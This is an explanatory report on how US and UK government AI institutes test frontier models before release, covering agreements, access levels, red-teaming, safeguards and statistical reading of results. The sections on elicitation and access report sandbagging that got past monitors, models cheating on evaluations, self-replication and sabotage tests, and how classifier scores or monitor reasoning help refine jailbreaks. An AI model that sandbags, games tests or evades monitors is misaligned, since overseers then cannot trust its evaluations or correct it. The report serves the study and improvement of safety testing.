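# Voluntary testing of AI models by government institutes before release

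## Government AI institutes and the origins of voluntary testing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies let government scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom test their most capable AI models before release, although no law in either country requires it. The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British ones work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They look mainly for ways a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and they tell the developer what they find. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a note on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, UK AISI says it does this so that governments learn what the risks are and developers get help securing their systems.

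### What the testers look at

These companies build *frontier models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic was in talks with US officials about that model's advanced hacking abilities. *Pre-release testing* is any test of a frontier model, or of the protections around it, before customers can use it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen.

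Testers need separate tests to find out what a model can do and whether its protections would stop a user from doing harm with it.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes code that exploits it. Refusals make the results less reliable, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Developers can avoid this problem by supplying a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training to refuse. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed protections for this reason.

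Testers also put much work into *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails at a hacking task on its first try in a chat window may succeed with a command line and twenty attempts. A model that uses tools like this over many steps is an *agent*. Even a simple agent, such as one that books a flight through a web browser, is awkward to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), pointed out that a check on the final booking can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

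*Safeguards* are the measures meant to keep people from misusing a model. They include training, filters, monitoring, and closing the accounts of people who keep asking for things like ransomware. One kind of safeguard is a *classifier*, a smaller model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one and flags or blocks harmful content, for instance by cutting off an answer that has turned into instructions for a nerve agent. Testers find out whether safeguards hold by *red-teaming*, which means attacking the system on purpose and with permission. They might, for example, pose as a safety inspector who needs the recipe for a nerve agent. The most valuable thing they can find is a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests, because an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new trick each time.

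One test can measure both a model's ability and its safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI built with CAISI, all on knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Judging the risk requires both results, because a model that knows no chemistry does no harm by answering, but the more it knows, the more its safety depends on safeguards that stop it from answering the wrong person.

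When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These cards are one of the few places where outsiders can see what government testers found. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

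### Who else tests

Developers also use *private evaluators*, which are non-government bodies that test models for them. The research organisation METR and the security company Irregular are both private evaluators. In a summary of its voluntary commitments last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists METR as an outside tester alongside CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic also runs *bug bounties* through the platform HackerOne, paying outsiders who report flaws, including flaws in its classifiers.

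A bounty attracts many attackers with many ideas. It works much better for testing safeguards than for testing abilities, since developers are unlikely to give the public a helpful-only model. Private evaluators can get deeper access, but only at the developer's invitation, and the Associated Press observed that the large AI companies can limit that access or do without the evaluation.

A government institute also depends on the developer's goodwill, but it has access to people who know how real attacks and weapons work, which other evaluators mostly lack. CAISI's remit includes developing tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. This partly answers Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn, who asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays once companies hire their own evaluators. It is a weaker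 answer for risks on which the state has no special knowledge, such as an agent that quietly ignores its instructions.

### Where the institutes sit and what they cannot do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It is meant to be industry's main government contact for testing. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The government gave the centre this longer name in the autumn of 2026, around the time of an executive order that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response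 Practices* reports the order without linking it to the new name, though the two seem clearly connected. Nearly all the documents on testing use the older name, CAISI.

UK AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is much larger than CAISI. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

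The United States has most of the leading AI developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The £66 million figure for the British budget fits the Associated Press's ratio better, and Transformer may have used an older budget figure.

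UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, may both receive more money. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. A bill from US Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

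That bill would also write CAISI into law for the first time. At present, the executive branch could close the centre at will. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the move fear that politics will affect the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

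Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. According to Transformer, nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. By contrast, the US road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISI and UK AISI can run similar tests on AI models, but only if the developers give them access.

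CAISI does not need anyone's agreement to test *open-weight* models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But these tests happen after release, when a warning can no longer keep the model off the market.

Other parts of the US government have powers that CAISI lacks. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and in 2026 it used that power against two Anthropic models. Executive Order 14409 also created a category of *covered frontier models*, those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. A model that could break into well-defended networks unaided would presumably qualify, but outsiders cannot check. In June 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA was building a classified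 system to decide which models are powerful enough to warrant government scrutiny. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities that summer, but it is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### From pledges to agreements

Voluntary government testing of AI models grew out of a series of promises. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release. The US government had no institute to do such testing at the time.

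In November 2023, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched its AI Safety Institute there. The same week, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and under an executive order that President Biden had just signed. Governments and several developers at the summit agreed in principle that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not binding, and within months there were complaints that some developers had not given the British institute the early access it expected.

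In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining which severe risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. The companies made a looser commitment on outside testing, which was to consider results from external evaluators, including governments, as appropriate. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was working to meet.

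In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering research and testing. These provided for access to particular models, which a general pledge does not.

Both institutes then changed their names and narrowed their aims. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence and security trade body ADS, repeats the government's explanation that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not bias or freedom of speech, and would work with the national security community. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move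 to Rebrand*, the old institute was to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks, while the new one would concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, examine foreign models for hidden back doors, and resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation abroad.

It is less clear how much the testing itself changed. UK AISI's research list still includes subjects well outside security in the narrow sense, such as whether AI systems could sway people's views. In the United States, a NIST presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China, none of which mentions testing before release. Testing continued, however. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported in September 2025 that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had helped the two companies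 find security problems in their systems. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden.

CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five.

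## What the agreements say and what access they give

CAISI has announced testing agreements with five developers but does not appear to have published their text. Outsiders know the terms mainly from two press releases, from August 2024 and May 2026. The British government has published several of its memoranda, but they mostly cover subjects other than testing, such as computing infrastructure and AI in public services.

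### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

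As NIST describes the agreements, the developers keep a lot of discretion. NIST did not say what counts as a major new model. A new flagship surely does, but a smaller, cheaper version or an update that gives an existing model better tools might not. NIST also gave no minimum time for testing, and an institute that gets a model three days before launch can do little with it. The memoranda themselves may settle these points, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, so compliance with even a precise clause would be voluntary.

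CAISI renegotiated both agreements to follow directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the White House's AI strategy of July 2025, according to NIST's press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under that plan, CAISI leads national-security assessments of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Regulators are also supposed to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A test result could therefore have legal consequences even though the developer was not required to allow the test.

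The changes to the clauses are not public, but the two press releases allow a rough comparison. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the state of international AI competition, and no longer mentioned the British institute. The basic exchange seems unchanged, with CAISI getting models before and after release and the developers getting its findings.

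Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI presumably signed on much the same terms. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's work with the government would include testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and helping to mitigate risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

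CAISI has revealed more about how it tests than about what the companies promised. It has not named the developers that supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. It says the agreements support testing in classified settings, which matters when the test itself is secret, for instance because a question about a nerve agent would reveal which production step the government considers hardest.

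Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI may therefore be showing its model to several agencies, which NIST did not list.

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the figure does not show how many models were tested before release. NIST gives it right after mentioning both pre-release evaluations and assessments after release, and does not split it between the two or say whether several tests of one model count as one evaluation. If the count began with the first agreements, it averages about two evaluations a month. A more detailed count may be slow to appear, since the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

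NIST also says the drafters left enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. Flexible terms are sensible when a new kind of agent can appear a month after the signing, but they make it harder to show that anyone has broken them. The announcements give no end date for the agreements and no notice period for a company that wants to leave.

In June 2026 an executive order invited developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. By September the White House had still not released its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

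### The British memoranda

The published British memoranda are between developers and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, signed the one with Anthropic on 13 February 2025, according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic presented it mainly as a way to explore how its model Claude could help people find government information and services online.

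OpenAI's memorandum followed in July. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" expanding the existing partnership between OpenAI and UK AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum does not promise access to models, has no end date, and is voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

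UK AISI must therefore have access to OpenAI's systems under some other arrangement. The institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the memorandum, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The terms of that earlier partnership do not appear to be public.

Google DeepMind made a firmer promise. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, commits the company to giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchanging information with the institute on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. But the memorandum does not define priority access, which could mean getting a model before other outside testers do, or just getting quicker help from engineers. A tester would want to know how many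 days of access the institute gets and whether it gets a helpful-only model.

The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. It contains no procedure for leaving early, but it is voluntary and non-binding, so either side could presumably just stop. On the day the memorandum was published, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum on safety research between Google DeepMind and UK AISI, under which the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two would publish joint reports. The DSIT text does not include those details, so this may be a separate document. The company had already been working with the institute on testing since November 2023.

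The OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda both have a clause on government contracts. Google DeepMind's participation is to "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for these contracts. The clause addresses an awkward situation in which DSIT wants these companies to supply public services and also houses the institute that looks for faults in their models.

Both texts also allow for separate, binding agreements. The most likely kind is a confidentiality contract, because few companies would show outsiders the design of their safeguards without one. If UK AISI has signed such contracts, it is legally bound to keep the information secret, but the developer's promise of access is still not legally binding.

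Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026, similar to its American one, Fox Business reported. The text of the UK agreement does not appear to be public either.

### Developers without a known agreement

In June 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models for voluntary review, and that the administration was pressing it by email to do so. Meta said it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. It does not appear to have announced a signing since. Tom's Hardware had reported in May that every major US frontier developer took part in voluntary testing before release, but that overlooked Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April.

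Amazon is also missing from both of CAISI's announcements, although it builds its own models and, like Meta, promised at the White House in 2023 to allow outside testing. Neither announcement names a Chinese developer or France's Mistral. In Britain, DSIT does not appear to have published a memorandum with Meta or xAI.

### What each level of access lets a tester learn

A developer can honour an agreement by giving testers an ordinary account or by giving them access to its safeguards and internal documents. Testers can learn far more from the second kind of access.

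**Ordinary queries.** A tester with an account on a near-final model can see what a customer would see. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns only that it refuses that wording. Early access can still help testers plan. In 2025 CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, to learn how the system fitted together, and then attacked the released version.

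A helpful-only model shows testers what information a model holds and also helps them judge jailbreaks. A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but garble the answer, leaving half the steps wrong. Testers can compare that answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question to see how much useful information the jailbreak obtained. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists precise scoring of harmful outputs among the benefits of supplying such models.

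Some developers let the institutes attack prototypes of safeguards while engineers can still redesign them. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to detect and stop jailbreaks. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes in repeated rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. However, results for a prototype may not hold for the version that customers get.

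Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier scores every message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An ordinary attacker sees the same block whether a message scores 0.95 or 0.55. A tester who can read the scores knows that the message at 0.55 nearly got through, and can keep adjusting it or have a program do so thousands of times.

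Some safeguards are monitoring models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a conversation is harmful. OpenAI let UK AISI read this reasoning. A monitor's score shows testers that an attack came close to getting past it, and the reasoning may show why, for example because the monitor accepted a user's claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Testers have to treat the reasoning with some care, since it does not always match what drove the model's decision.

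Testers learn from design documents and internal policies where the protections sit and what each one checks. Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. OpenAI shared details of its safeguard design and its internal guidance on biological misuse. Testers need the rules to recognise a failure, because a model that explains how a virus enters a cell may be giving an acceptable biology lesson.

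**Selective disabling.** Developers usually layer several protections, and a tester who attacks them all at once cannot tell which one stopped the attack. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when the same attacks fool every layer. A tester can find out which case is closer to the truth by switching layers off in turn. OpenAI disabled some protections for UK AISI, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept locking the testers out.

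**Early training checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. With a series of them, a tester could see when a dangerous ability first appeared and might have months rather than weeks to prepare for it. Checkpoints from before and after safety training could also show whether the training removed a behaviour or only made it rarer in tests.

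Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester who has them can retrain the model to see how easily a thief could remove its refusals, and can examine its internal workings for signs of hidden behaviour. Having the weights can make some other kinds of access unnecessary. For example, a tester with enough skill and computing power could make a helpful-only version instead of asking for one.

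OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account on 12 September 2025 of what it had given the institutes. The table shows these accounts alongside the main drawback of each kind of access.

| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries before release | Yes | Yes | News of an unreleased product may leak |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Serious misuse if outsiders get in |
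| Safeguard prototypes | Yes | Yes | Engineers' time |
| Classifier scores | Not mentioned | Yes | Attacks become easier to refine |
| Monitor's reasoning | Yes | Not mentioned | Reveals what the monitor overlooks |
| Design documents and policies | Yes | Yes | Trade secrets |
| Selective disabling | Yes | Versions from unprotected to fully protected | Custom engineering |
| Early training checkpoints | Not mentioned | Unclear | Reveals training methods |
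| Model weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A thief could keep the model for good |

The entry on Anthropic's checkpoints is unclear because the company says the institutes had access "at various stages of model development", which could mean checkpoints or just successive versions of a nearly finished system. Anthropic describes both institutes' access together, while OpenAI's list of deeper access covers only UK AISI. CAISI may have had the same access to OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI does not say so.

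Less information is public for 2026. The GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable system cards credit UK AISI with finding weaknesses, which shows that the institute tested those models or their safeguards, but not whether it also had scores, documents or weights. In the United States, CAISI's statement in May suggests that access to models with reduced or removed safeguards had become routine.

Deep access partly makes up for a government team's limited time, since the team has weeks to test a model while criminals can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. It also helps prepare for an insider talking or a document leaking. But real attackers do not have this access, as OpenAI itself points out, and some of the failures that UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover. The results therefore help show where a safeguard is weak, but they are a poor guide to how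 often someone will break it.

Anthropic says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement. A proper test would be to give two equally skilled teams different levels of access to the same system and compare what they find.

### What access costs the developer

The most certain burden on developers is staff time. UK AISI's teams met OpenAI's roughly once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations for the tests. Anthropic kept channels open for daily communication with the institutes during critical phases. Providing an ordinary account takes almost no staff time. Providing prototypes or selectively disabling safeguards takes a good deal, mostly from the people who understand the safeguards best, and often just before a launch, when they are busiest. Providing checkpoints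 could take even more, since an unfinished model may not run properly without help from the team training it.

Access also puts a developer's trade secrets at risk, and the developer may never learn that one has leaked. Checkpoints and design documents show how a company builds its systems, and a rival would learn a lot from them. The institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, so the people who read these documents may later work for a competitor. Confidentiality contracts reduce this risk but can't remove it, because those people will still remember what they learned.

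Giving testers access also creates a risk of theft. A developer can close a stolen account and fix a leaked jailbreak. A stolen list of known weaknesses is more serious, because attackers can use each entry until engineers fix it. Stolen access to a helpful-only model is worse still, since an intruder would not need a jailbreak, but the developer can cut off that access if the model runs on its own computers. It cannot cut off access to weights that have been copied, which is probably why neither company mentions handing them over, although weights would let testers learn the most.

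Classified testing makes this problem harder because secure government networks are cut off from the public internet, so a tester inside one cannot log in to the developer's usual service. The developer either puts the weights on government machines or runs the model in a data centre cleared for secret work. NIST says the agreements support classified testing but does not say which of these methods CAISI uses.

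### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

Testers also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, even by accident, and the next model will score well without being any safer or more able. Some questions would be dangerous to publish. But when a tester queries a model on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question. Moving the model to the tester's computers protects the questions but exposes the weights.

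The simplest remedy is for the developer to promise either not to store the testers' queries or to let only a few named people see them. This takes little effort and works with any kind of test, but the tester usually cannot confirm that the developer has kept the promise.

Another remedy is to keep a set of questions permanently secret from developers, so that nobody can train on them. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on such sequestered data, according to Executive Gov. If the model runs on the developer's machines, however, each test reveals some of the questions to the developer, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. This is expensive when each question requires a virologist or a skilled hacker.

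CAISI is also looking for technical solutions. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards reported. One well-known technique for this purpose is the *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test in an enclave could work like this:

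1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the questions.
3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks that this is the program they agreed on, and only then releases its key.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers inside the enclave.
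5. Only the agreed result comes out, such as a score of 312 out of 600.

Testing a model inside a secure enclave on a chip hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. The enclave could also take a fingerprint of the model, which would let the tester check later whether the developer released the same version. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

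Purely mathematical methods require much less of that trust. With *homomorphic encryption*, for example, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But this is far slower than ordinary calculation, and for now it is impractical for frontier models.

Enclaves work well for a fixed list of questions that a program can score. They are much less useful for red-teaming, because a person has to read each reply to decide what to try next, and the developer will want to see the successful attacks, which it needs in order to fix the weaknesses they exploited.

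## Testing a model's dangerous capabilities before release

An institute gets a version of a model from its developer and chooses tasks to test what it can do. The testers try to bring out the model's full ability, run each task several times, compare the results with those of other models and of people, and report what they found. A mistake at any of these steps can make the model look weaker, stronger or better behaved than the one customers will use.

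UK AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, according to its blog archive. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, and the two published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They called both evaluations "pre-deployment", but published the results after the models were on sale. The partnership has continued, and in July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which they found weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

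The 2024 results are now mostly out of date. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The post also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network.

### The version under test

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so testers may get a checkpoint that differs from the finished product. After its April post, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did better on the same network and finished a second one that no earlier model had finished. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, notes that the institute's estimate of what AI can do may change noticeably without any new model coming out. If a developer releases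 a stronger version than the one it submitted, the institute's result will be too low. Testers could repeat a few tasks on the released version, which would catch a large difference but probably not a small one.

The safeguards may differ too, often on purpose. In a 2026 test in which agents also had live internet access, UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on an OpenAI model to measure its underlying capability, according to OpenAI. Results without these classifiers don't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. When UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

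### The tasks

UK AISI uses two main kinds of hacking task. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. These challenges test single skills. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out many steps in sequence. The range that Mythos Preview finished, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it.

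In chemistry and biology, testers begin by asking models questions. They also ask them to write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment has failed because, as the AI Security Institute points out, knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful as a PhD researcher. The institute has also studied novices in a real laboratory. People without training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Such a study needs recruits, laboratory space and time for cultures to grow, so testers can hardly repeat it for each new model in the week before launch. They probably have to rely mostly on written tasks and infer from earlier laboratory work what a good score would mean in practice.

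Tests of autonomy cover what a model might do without a person directing it. UK AISI's RepliBench tasks measure the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The institute also checks whether models sabotage AI safety research when they work as assistants in a simulated AI company.

Strong models can be hard to tell apart when the test tasks are too easy. UK AISI's capture-the-flag suite has only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five every time, and the sixth once the testers lifted a limit on how much text it could process. The suite therefore cannot show how long a task must be before either model starts to fail.

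A model can also fail a task for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. UK AISI built its second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the network and never finished. The institute acknowledged that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Elicitation

Testers have to decide how long to let a model keep trying. They set this limit in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who let the model use more tokens might get better results.

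The institute uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running measure of progress, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The low limit keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit understates their ability more than it does that of older models.

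A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed the model to underperform, it could do so in ways that got past monitors built to catch this. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, not that it has done so unprompted in a government test. Still, testers have less reason to trust a low score from such a model.

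Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model comes across the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, an automatic marker will score it as though it had broken in. Testers can detect this by reading the transcript, but agents now produce more text than anyone has time to read. In one test from late 2026, the median run used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that was presumably the model rereading its own earlier work, but the rest is still a lot to check. UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators choose which parts of an agent's work to read closely.

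### Repeated attempts and comparisons

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

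Comparisons between models are fair only if every model is tested under similar conditions. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran several older models only five times with that limit, and never gave two of the oldest more than 10 million tokens. The gap between the newest and oldest models therefore partly reflects different token limits, though Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.6 does not.

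Comparisons with people are rougher. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours. In the capture-the-flag suite, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to guess how long the rest would take. It has only a few timings for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

The human scores in chemistry and biology depend on whom the institute counts as an expert. Its experts answered 48% of the chemistry questions and 38% of the biology questions correctly. They held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know the rules on dangerous pathogens well but have no experience growing them. A model that beats the group's average may still know less than a specialist in the virus a question is about.

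Mythos Preview's April result supports UK AISI's fairly narrow conclusion that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The test range had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing, but in its April post it did not say which safeguards, if any, were off.

### What ten attempts can show

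In May the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the April one.

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if the testers could run it forever. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of this rate, and statisticians express the uncertainty as an interval. An exact 95% interval leaves out rates so low that the model would do this well or better less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that it would do this badly or worse less than 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

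The two intervals overlap a lot, but a more direct check is how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. The two checkpoints together succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, those nine successes would split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time, so the counts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. Counting completed steps also helps, because an attempt that fails at step 31 then counts for more than one that fails at step 4.

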